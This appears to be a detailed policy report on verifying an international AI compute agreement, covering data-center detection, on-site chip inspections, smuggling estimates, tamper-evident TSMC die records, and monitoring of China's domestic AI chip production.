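Inspectors can't skip data centers, because production accounts cover only chips made after monitoring starts. Sales records may show who bought older chips, but not where those chips are now.

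Data centers are also the only place to learn what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which operators account for every hour of chip use and inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They also see promise in limiting the connections between chips, for example by giving groups of 128 chips fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they couldn't efficiently share the data that a large training run needs. Inspectors could check the links without reading any code. Most of the other methods still need years of research.

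### How outsiders find a large site

Epoch AI starts with company announcements, news, social media posts and permits, then looks for the site in satellite images. An AI data center gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment usually sits on the roof or around the building, in rows of boxes topped with fans. Backup generators stand in lines along the walls, and an electrical substation is normally nearby. A similar building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is more likely to be a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

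Researchers find some data centers by accident. Epoch AI's team came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's IT power, which is the power available to servers, networking and storage:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

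There is plenty of time to spot data center construction in satellite images. It takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years at the sites Epoch AI tracks, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The images can also show that a company's claim is wrong. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows that the foundations weren't finished.

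It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running. For a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on cars parked outside, water vapor above the cooling towers, and the colored streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images.

### What the public map covers

Epoch AI's map had 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched in November 2025 (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). A year later, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. The table shows the five largest and, for comparison, the Huawei site.

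| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |
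| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

Larger sites are coming. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

Epoch AI estimates that its map covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. In September, with 86 sites mapped, its estimate was 44 percent (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Adding 13 sites raised the share by only two points, presumably because the world's capacity also grew. The capacity missing from the map may not be hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 megawatts, which leaves out many older and smaller ones.

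Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. When the map had 86 sites, only three were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. A Chinese research institute with government ties counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), a joint study by an American intelligence company and a Washington think tank. Some of these may be small or may never have opened, but the gap between the two counts is still very large.

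Even for sites on the map, the estimates are too rough to replace a count. Epoch AI's figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Abilene, that range is about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. At the low end, with the same chips, the site would have about 290,000 fewer H100-equivalents than the table gives. That difference is well above the 160,000 that a state would need for a six-month training run of 10^27 operations.

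Estimating the number of chips from a site's power adds another error. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing power at Huawei's Wuhu site by 45 percent, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimate of the site's electrical power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI lowered its count of one Huawei model from 100,700 chips to 22,800 and added about 150,000 chips of three other models, more than half of them Nvidia H20s. These changes raised the number of chips listed by 72 percent, and satellite images would not have shown the difference.

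### How much power would a forbidden run need?

At about 1.4 kilowatts each, cooling included, 160,000 H100s draw about 224 megawatts. That is more than a quarter of San Diego's average demand.

The site would probably need more capacity than 224 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. If that covers only the servers, Epoch AI's allowance of 14 percent for other computing equipment and an average of 30 percent for cooling and other overheads raise it to about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, or 285 megawatts for 160,000 chips. The 224 megawatts is closer to everyday use, since data centers typically consume 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

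Newer chips do the same work with less power. The next table gives the capacity needed for 160,000 H100-equivalents, using power figures from actual sites for the newer chips and adding 30 percent for cooling and other overheads.

| Chips | Capacity per H100-equivalent | All at one site | At each of 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.8 kW | 285 MW | 14 MW |
| Nvidia Blackwell generation, as at Abilene | 1.05 kW | 168 MW | 8 MW |
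| Google TPU v7, as at Lake Mariner | 0.93 kW | 149 MW | 7 MW |
| Mostly Huawei Ascend 910C, as at Horinger | 2.7 kW | 437 MW | 22 MW |

A single secret site would be easy to notice whichever of these chips it used. With Blackwells, it would need about one and a quarter buildings like those at Abilene, plus chillers and a substation. Twenty sites of 8 megawatts each would be much harder to notice. Each would be less than a tenth of the size at which Epoch AI usually starts looking, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that small data centers can occupy existing buildings without any of the usual outward signs.

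### Can several sites train one model?

To train a model at several sites, a developer can put a full copy at each one. Each site trains its copy on different data, and the sites then combine the changes. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and each site sends two bytes per parameter. That is 16 trillion bits, which take 40 seconds to send over a connection of 400 gigabits a second. If a training step takes ten seconds, the sites spend most of their time waiting when they exchange changes after every step, but only about 4 percent of it when they do so every hundred steps. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and training may become less efficient.

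Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers and reported that its network was fast enough to keep them synchronized, but those were large sites linked by Google's own connections. Training across scattered small sites is much less advanced. In mid-2026 the largest successful decentralized run had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* claims that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. Because this is a company blog post, it is weak evidence that a leading model could be trained that way.

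A government could also accept considerable inefficiency. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily afford a run split across sites even if it cost, for example, 30 percent more than a centralized one. If the extra cost were all chip time, the state would need 208,000 H100-equivalents instead of 160,000. If it used Blackwells spread over 20 sites, each site would need about 11 megawatts. The 0.1 percent record is a reason to doubt that a state could do this today, but it doesn't justify designing a lasting agreement around large sites alone.

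### Checking a declared site

Before a visit, the operator would give inspectors a floor plan and a list of every AI chip's serial number and location. Inspectors could begin by counting racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips. At 72 chips to a rack, as in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, they would fill 4,200 racks. Two inspectors could divide the racks between them and, at ten seconds each, count them all in about six hours.

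A rack count would reveal missing racks but not chips removed from inside them, so inspectors would also choose chips at random from the list and have technicians open the servers listed as holding them. If 64,000 of the B300s (roughly 160,000 H100-equivalents) were missing, 13 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. A careful state would instead take a few chips from each of many sites, and inspectors would then need several hundred checks, according to the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use.

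For each chip they selected, inspectors would compare its serial number with the list. A server can report its chips' numbers electronically. This is fast, but the operator controls the server and could make it report a chip that had been removed. Inspectors would do better to start the machine with their own software and run a short speed test, which a dummy chip would fail. They could also read the marking on the chip itself, but only for a smaller sample, because many new chips sit under cooling plates and checking them is slow. They should also compare the lists from all sites, since the same number in two places would mean that someone had copied it.

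After the count, inspectors could seal the servers and install cameras at the exits so that no chips leave unrecorded. Repairs would be the main nuisance. If 5 percent of the chips at a site like Abilene failed each year, technicians would replace about 40 a day. They could take spares from one sealed store and put the failed chips in another, so that on their next visit inspectors could match every removal with a replacement.

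Electricity meters would be a useful cross-check but couldn't replace the count. Removing 1 percent of the chips would lower the site's consumption by about 1 percent, far less than the normal variation in a working data center.

These checks need little new technology. *Summary*, a 2026 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says physical inspections could begin almost immediately if states agreed to give access.

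### Where inspections would run into trouble

Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts. China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers that year, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), so the two counts must use different definitions. An inspectorate could visit several hundred declared sites, since the IAEA already covers more sites than that. But most would have few AI chips or none. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to computing other than AI, and a state could put AI chips in one hall of an ordinary data center without changing its appearance much.

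The sites also change quickly. In one update in October 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses, from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents. The increase alone would be enough for the six-month run. If inspectors visited once a year, their list would be badly out of date for most of the year, so operators would have to report each delivery as it arrived.

States may refuse to open military sites. Strider and SCSP found that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved in China's AI data centers have documented ties to the military, the defense industry or bodies under American sanctions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that military use of AI "leaves essentially no public trace". The United States has sensitive sites too, including those that run the government's classified networks. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep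 AI data centers out of military facilities, where verification would be much harder. An agreement could require this, but inspectors would still need a way to check that a closed base contained no AI chips.

A state could also hide chips in an ordinary industrial plant. A large aluminum smelter can use several hundred megawatts, so an extra 8 megawatts for chips would be a small part of its load. A state could also avoid the public grid by generating its own power. Heat-sensing satellites might help find chips in buildings that otherwise have no reason to be warm. One launched in March 2026 can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across, and the Federation of American Scientists expects that resolution to show useful details of buildings. The heat of a few thousand chips would be much harder to pick out inside a smelter or steelworks.

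### Should inspectors follow the chips or look for the buildings?

Scher and Thiergart recommend both monitoring data centers and tracking chips from the factory, but think an international agreement should rely mainly on the tracking. They argue that a state with enough chips could probably hide 5,000 of them at a time, because those chips would use 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. According to MIRI's summary of the same paper, which isn't independent support, watching large sites would also encourage cheats to use smaller ones.

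Evidence is mixed on how well outsiders can find hidden data centers. Epoch AI has mapped nearly half the world's AI computing capacity using mostly public information, and governments have intelligence agencies and better satellites. But few of the owners of those mapped sites were trying to hide them. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could always recognize even a very large data center without knowing where to look.

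People may be a bigger risk to a cheat than satellites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six main ways of verifying an agreement, though they are unsure how effective these would be. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Splitting a project among 20 sites means more builders, technicians and network engineers who might talk. If each site independently had a probability *p* of discovery, the probability that someone would find at least one is

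1 − (1 − *p*)^20

This comes to 88 percent if each site has a 10 percent chance of discovery, but only 18 percent if each has a 1 percent chance. Nobody knows the real probability, and one informant might expose several sites at once. But under this formula, dividing the chips helps a cheat only if a small site is much harder to find than a large one. Scher and Thiergart make a good case that this is true for satellites and power records, but it is less clear for informants.

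Their second argument is that chips are closer than data centers are to what an agreement would regulate. If states had to declare every data center above 5 megawatts, inspectors would spend much of their time asking to enter sensitive buildings that contain no AI chips. This is a sound reason not to inspect every data center, but inspectors would still need to visit the ones with AI chips.

They also point out that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 fabs needed for AI chips. This is true of the chips that American companies design, though a secret packaging line or a store of memory could still make the count less reliable. But China is building its own supply chain, which is the hardest for outsiders to monitor, and data centers provide some of the missing evidence. At Horinger's efficiency, 160,000 H100-equivalents would need about 437 megawatts, more than two and a half times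 as much as with Blackwells. For now, that extra power use makes Chinese chips the easiest to notice once they are running, but this advantage will shrink as the chips improve.

The case for tracking chips gets stronger with time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If both trends continued, a run that draws 224 megawatts today would draw about 47 after one year and 10 after two. A state would need new chips to benefit from the hardware gains, and a count at the factories might prevent it from getting them, but it could run better algorithms on chips it already had. Better algorithms alone would reduce the run's draw to about 75 megawatts after one year and 25 after two.

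## What about chips made before the agreement or lost between sites?

Even perfect inspection of every factory from the first day of an agreement would miss the chips that had already left. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million AI chips in the world. Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of them to named companies and another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

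Koopmanschap and Barten give their total in chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents. Their figure for China is close to the total of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies China had legally bought or made by the end of 2025. Their overall total is higher than the 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026, probably because it includes more of the chips shipped in late 2025.

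Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when a state joins. But any chips they miss in that search will remain uncounted for as long as the chips work.

### How fast does an old mistake fade?

Suppose inspectors miss 1 million H100-equivalents out of a world stock of 20 million. After *t* years, the hidden chips' share of the stock is

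hidden share = hidden chips × ½^(*t* ÷ *L*) ÷ (starting stock × *g*^*t*)

Here *L* is the time in years in which half the chips fail, and *g* is the factor by which the world's stock grows each year. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years, so the table uses *L* = 3 and *L* = 6. The table also compares a constant stock, where new chips only replace failed ones (*g* = 1), with a stock that doubles every year (*g* = 2). Doubling is plausible without a treaty, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026.

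| Years after the count | Hidden H100-equivalents still working | Share if the world's stock stays level | Share if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 794,000–891,000 | 4.0–4.5% | 2.0–2.2% |
| 3 | 500,000–707,000 | 2.5–3.5% | 0.3–0.4% |
| 5 | 315,000–561,000 | 1.6–2.8% | 0.05–0.09% |

A strict agreement therefore needs a better baseline than a loose one. Hidden chips soon become a tiny fraction of the total if factories keep making new ones, but if a treaty freezes production, only breakdowns reduce their share. Stored chips would also probably outlast the three to six years estimated for chips in use.

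The hidden chips could still be dangerous as their share shrinks. At the start, 1 million hidden H100-equivalents would be about six times the 160,000 needed for a six-month training run of 10^27 operations. If better algorithms halved that requirement every year, it would fall to 20,000 after three years. Up to half of the hidden chips may have failed by then, which would leave at least 500,000, or 25 times the requirement.

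### Rebuilding the baseline from records

Inspectors could trace many of the chips made before the agreement using records from the fab onward. TSMC's records should show how many dies of each design it made and for which customer. Packaging plants know how many finished chips they shipped, and designers such as Nvidia know who bought them. Server makers can match chips to servers, customs records can show which country the servers entered, and the buyer's inventory should list where they are now. Inspectors would then visit the sites and subtract from the total the chips they found and any the owner could prove were destroyed.

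For example, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia surveyed the company's sites and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The missing 50,000, about 111,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, would be enough on their own for a six-month run if the state accepted a delay of less than three months. Epoch AI only suspects that missing processors went to China, and its model allows for the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, adds that Megaspeed's owners are hard to identify and may have ties to China.

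Import records are harder to use when chips are sold as part of larger purchases. C4ADS describes suppliers with no credentials for handling restricted chips selling them to Chinese institutions within multimillion-dollar contracts. Smugglers also falsify shipping documents. Records from before October 2022, when the United States first restricted AI chips in general, are probably more accurate because buyers had less reason to hide their identities.

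Even accurate factory records can list the wrong customer. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If each of the 2 million was only as fast as an Nvidia A100, they would equal about 630,000 H100s before any losses in packaging. An inspector counting TSMC's wafers would have included them all, but the sales ledger would have listed the front companies as the buyers. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says the United States is investigating TSMC after some of its chips were found in Huawei's Ascend 910B processors. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled both dies and high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect.

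### Could TSMC lock its records now?

A tester burns a permanent number into the die, and that number could expose this kind of deception. An inspector who read it inside a Huawei processor could trace the die to a wafer and an order. The blogger nacicankaya proposes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that TSMC protect its list of these numbers against tampering before any treaty exists.

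Inspectors can read the number, called an electronic chip ID (ECID), through four or five test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. An attacker could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses but couldn't restore blown ones. Writing a chosen number would take a focused ion beam and a bare die, and the repackaged chip would probably show signs of tampering.

A company insider might find it easier to change the production records. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people for allegedly stealing secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometer process, and investigators found they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images. Someone with similar access to the production database could delete the entries for dies that a smuggler took.

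TSMC would make such changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string of characters. The same record always gives the same string, but changing even one digit of the record gives a completely different string. With a good modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two records that give the same string.

TSMC would hash each die's record, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one string remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last string is its root. For four dies with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the root is

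root = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄))

If someone later alters the third die's record, *h*₃ changes, which changes the hash of the pair that contains it and then the root, so the root no longer matches the published one. TSMC would publish only one root for each batch of dies, so competitors would learn nothing about its output. To prove that a particular die was on the list, TSMC would reveal that die's record and one neighboring hash from each level of the tree, or 25 hashes for a list of 20 million dies. Web browsers already rely on the same method to check the certificates that identify websites.

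The published root would prove only that nobody had changed the list since publication, not who owns a die, where it is or whether it works. If TSMC had left dies off the list from the beginning, the root would still match, and inspectors would discover the omission only by finding one of those dies. nacicankaya considers this unlikely for chips made before governments had a strong reason to produce any secretly. That argument is more persuasive for early batches than for those made after treaty talks begin. The scheme also wouldn't cover dies from Chinese fabs unless those fabs adopted it too.

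TSMC has not confirmed that it has a complete archive. nacicankaya infers that one exists from the 2013 industry standard for chip identifiers and from manufacturers' need to trace faults. The inference is reasonable, but TSMC could have deleted old records or kept them in a form that doesn't identify individual dies. TSMC could settle the question with little effort. A root would be more credible if TSMC published it before a dispute rather than during one.

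### How many chips go missing?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's stock, a third of China's total and four times the amount needed for the six-month run.

The estimate combines two approaches. One starts with the chips that indictments and news reports allege left legitimate channels, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that total to account for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The other approach multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

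The first approach depends heavily on two cases that nobody has proven in court, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, which account for nearly 90 percent of the 282,000. It also depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at 10 to 80 percent. If every allegation were true, a 10 percent detection rate would imply a total of 2.8 million smuggled H100-equivalents, and an 80 percent rate about 350,000.

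Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's:

| Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | Smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The overlap between these estimates is weaker support than it looks because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took its dealer numbers for 2024 from CNAS.

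In the largest prosecution, the US Justice Department accuses several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company. Prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China, all in April and May 2025. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* lists three more cases from the second half of that year. In one, prosecutors accused four people of conspiring to send thousands of Nvidia processors to China through Malaysia and Thailand. By comparison, the 50 shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025 were worth about $13.4 million. Trade records seem to reveal many small shipments, while the biggest cases came from investigators who gained access to a company's internal dealings.

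The Decoder reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, treats smuggling as an established fact, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has denied there is any evidence of diversion. Nvidia told Asia Times that it sells only to well-known partners who help it follow the export rules. Huang's denial is hard to accept given the indictments and the photographs of banned chips on sale in China, though the total smuggled could still be well below Epoch AI's median estimate.

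Beijing may know about chips smuggled past American controls. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them, and Bloomberg found project documents showing plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers in western China. If China joined an agreement, it could declare such chips like any others. Their owners would be more willing to come forward if the United States promised not to punish anyone for chips declared by a certain date. Without that promise, honest buyers and the Chinese government would have a reason to leave the chips out of the baseline.

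### Following a chip from factory to rack

Once an agreement begins, a chain of custody could prevent new losses. Each company that handled a chip would sign for its ECID when the chip arrived and again when it left. If a crate disappeared, the last company to sign would have to explain it. Inspectors would still need to open some crates, because a dishonest shipper and receiver could sign for chips that were no longer there.

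*U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in China* (Nusca, 2025) describes a Reuters report that American authorities hid trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers. Most trackers were in the packaging, so they would stop being useful once someone unpacked the servers.

For chips that have reached a data center, Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compares three ways to check their location. Inspectors can visit, which is reliable but expensive. An auditor can direct a video tour, though an operator might stage it or fake it with AI. Or a trusted server nearby can send the chip a message and time the reply. The chip signs its answer, so another computer can't easily reply in its place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply sets a limit on the distance:

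maximum distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in the Malaysian state of Johor gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away and can't be in China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since a busy network may have caused the delay.

This method works only while a chip has power and a connection, so Avellar warns that it gives little visibility during shipping and storage. Chips are easiest to steal at those stages. A chip in a secret data center wouldn't reply, so inspectors would know it was missing but not where to look. Scher and Thiergart expect location checks built into chips to come later than physical inspections.

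A single inspection at installation isn't enough either. Epoch AI's list of smuggled chips includes an order for about 2,400 processors, which was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to check the installation. Repeated location checks would make it harder to move chips after inspectors leave.

The US Chip Security Act would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists no later action, including passage by either chamber. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also treats the bill as a proposal. The Senate passed a different bill in May 2026 that would pay whistleblowers for information on chip smuggling, according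 to Senator Warner's office (2026), but it still needed the House's approval.

Nvidia opposes adding backdoors or kill switches to its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill of the same name, replies that the bill doesn't require any mechanism that could disable a chip or restrict where it works. Even if the bill became law, it would help little with the baseline count, because its requirements apply before export and millions of chips have already left the United States.

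Staffing is another limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would still leave a gap. She suggests letting accredited private auditors do much of the checking. An international inspectorate could use them too, but states would have to agree on whom to accredit.

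### How much could China hide before a deal?

For *AI 2040: Plan A*, its 2026 proposal for a joint American and Chinese system of AI controls, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) if it began a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that both China's effort and the American response are competent. It counts China as successful if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if American officials strongly suspect one.

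The plan would find the rest by first locating the giant data centers, then tracing other chips through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text, says this could account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. The 1.5 percent left unaccounted for is near the top of the AI Futures Project's range, so it is more a bad case than the expected one.

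The percentages are small partly because the plan assumes a huge stock. Its scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, ten times as many as at the end of 2025. The percentages therefore amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and even the low end is enough for the six-month run. The 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already brought to China would be 0.3 percent of the scenario's stock, but they were about 3 percent of the real stock in 2025. If a deal came sooner, or chip production grew more slowly, the same number of hidden chips would be a larger share of the stock.

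The smuggling record gives some reason to think the range is too low. Private dealers moved those chips without a government program, and a state could move more. But the dealers faced the weak enforcement of 2024 and 2025, and the plan assumes that Washington tightens its controls well before signing.

The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing *Plan A* and are still substantially uncertain. It lists the subject as a priority for more research. The plan also calls for faster work on lie detectors and on ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data, which might help find a covert project after it starts.

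One critic argued that a covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the median estimate, would match the computing power of at least 1.5 million human brains, assuming each brain performs a quadrillion operations a second. One of the plan's authors replied that this estimate doesn't account for the chance of detection. In the scenario itself, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the plan's authors expect it to progress slowly because it has so much less computing power than the legal projects. Astral Codex Ten reports their calculation that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

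Another objection is that the plan makes research public, so a hidden project could use every new algorithm. The plan allows for this by having legal AI development advance mainly by adding chips, which a covert project can't copy, and by limiting new algorithms. This depends on governments being able to slow algorithmic progress, which is much harder to inspect than a factory. One critic also argued that a hidden project would suffer badly if it couldn't buy new chips, and that turning its AI into military power would require construction that satellites could see.

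The assumed one-year head start may also be too short, because a state could stockpile chips throughout the treaty talks, as Chinese buyers did with memory before the 2024 controls. Governments could reduce the advantage of an early start by asking chip companies to preserve their sales and production records when talks begin, or earlier.

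## How could China's domestic production be monitored under a US-China agreement?

Records at TSMC and Nvidia can't show how many AI chips China's own factories make, so inspectors would have to count them inside China. There are few enough factories for inspectors to visit. But the highest outside estimate of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 is four times the lowest, and some of the factories grew by getting around American sanctions, which gives their owners a reason to keep inspectors out.

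### The Chinese supply chain

SMIC is the main Chinese maker of advanced logic dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues projected that its capacity for 7-nanometer and newer processes would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own fabs through a network of affiliated companies. Patel and colleagues estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Reuters report that another chipmaker, Huali, is preparing a 7-nanometer line in Shanghai.

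CXMT is China's leading memory maker. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists three working CXMT fabs that make ordinary DRAM and reports that the company has sent HBM samples to Chinese chip designers. South Korean memory makers stack their own dies, but in China two packaging companies, JCET and Tongfu, were building lines in 2025 to stack dies from CXMT's wafers. Inspectors would therefore have to follow memory wafers from one company to another.

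Huawei designs most Chinese AI chips. Its closest domestic competitor, Cambricon, aims to deliver about 500,000 in 2026, more than triple its 2025 total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

| Stage | Company and place | Capacity or status |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | SMIC | About 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 |
| Logic dies | Huawei-linked fabs, including PXW in Shenzhen | Expanding since 2022 |
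| Logic dies | Huali, Shanghai | Preparing a 7-nanometer line |
| DRAM wafers | CXMT, Hefei (two fabs) and Beijing | About 100,000 wafers a month each |
| DRAM wafers, some for HBM | CXMT, Shanghai | Volume production in 2027 |
| HBM stacking | CXMT, Shanghai | Plant due by the end of 2026 |
| HBM | XMC, Wuhan | Line for 3,000 wafers a month, production unconfirmed |
| HBM stacking | JCET and Tongfu | Building capacity in 2025 |

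Company filings give an incomplete picture of China's HBM production. CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project, although the company is reportedly building a stacking plant worth at least $2.5 billion. Tongfu has reportedly produced HBM samples, but its filings mention only the packaging of DRAM and flash memory.

### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Patel and colleagues call that figure far too low and count 805,000, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

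Imported parts may explain much of the gap. Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies from TSMC through front companies, enough for about 1.45 million of its 910C processors, which use two dies each. It also had a large stock of South Korean memory. An estimate of what Chinese factories could make on their own would leave out most of the chips Huawei built from these parts.

Forecasts for 2026 disagree partly because some count dies and others count chips. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, says Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies. That figure includes dies already in stock and depends on Huawei's own yield forecasts. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million finished chips, the same number given in a Wall Street Journal report it cites. Huawei's main chips have two logic dies each, so 1.6 million dies would make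 only about 800,000 of them, about half Epoch AI's forecast. Either Huawei has raised its plans since the Bloomberg report, or someone confused dies with chips.

Memory is another point of disagreement. The table shows the totals Epoch AI worked out for each source of memory to reach its figure of 1.5 million chips, though it considers the exact mix uncertain. It estimates that the chips are together equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

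| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory that probably isn't HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Three forecasts of Chinese HBM production range from about 1 million to 7 million stacks, and all three are guesses about production lines that had barely started. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs implies about 1 million stacks, at four per chip. Patel and colleagues expected enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, which implies about 2 million stacks, at eight per chip. AI Frontiers forecast 7 million.

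Estimates also change as new data arrive. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which draws on SemiAnalysis data, projected 1.9 million Huawei AI chips for 2024 and 2025 together, but SemiAnalysis later counted 1.3 million.

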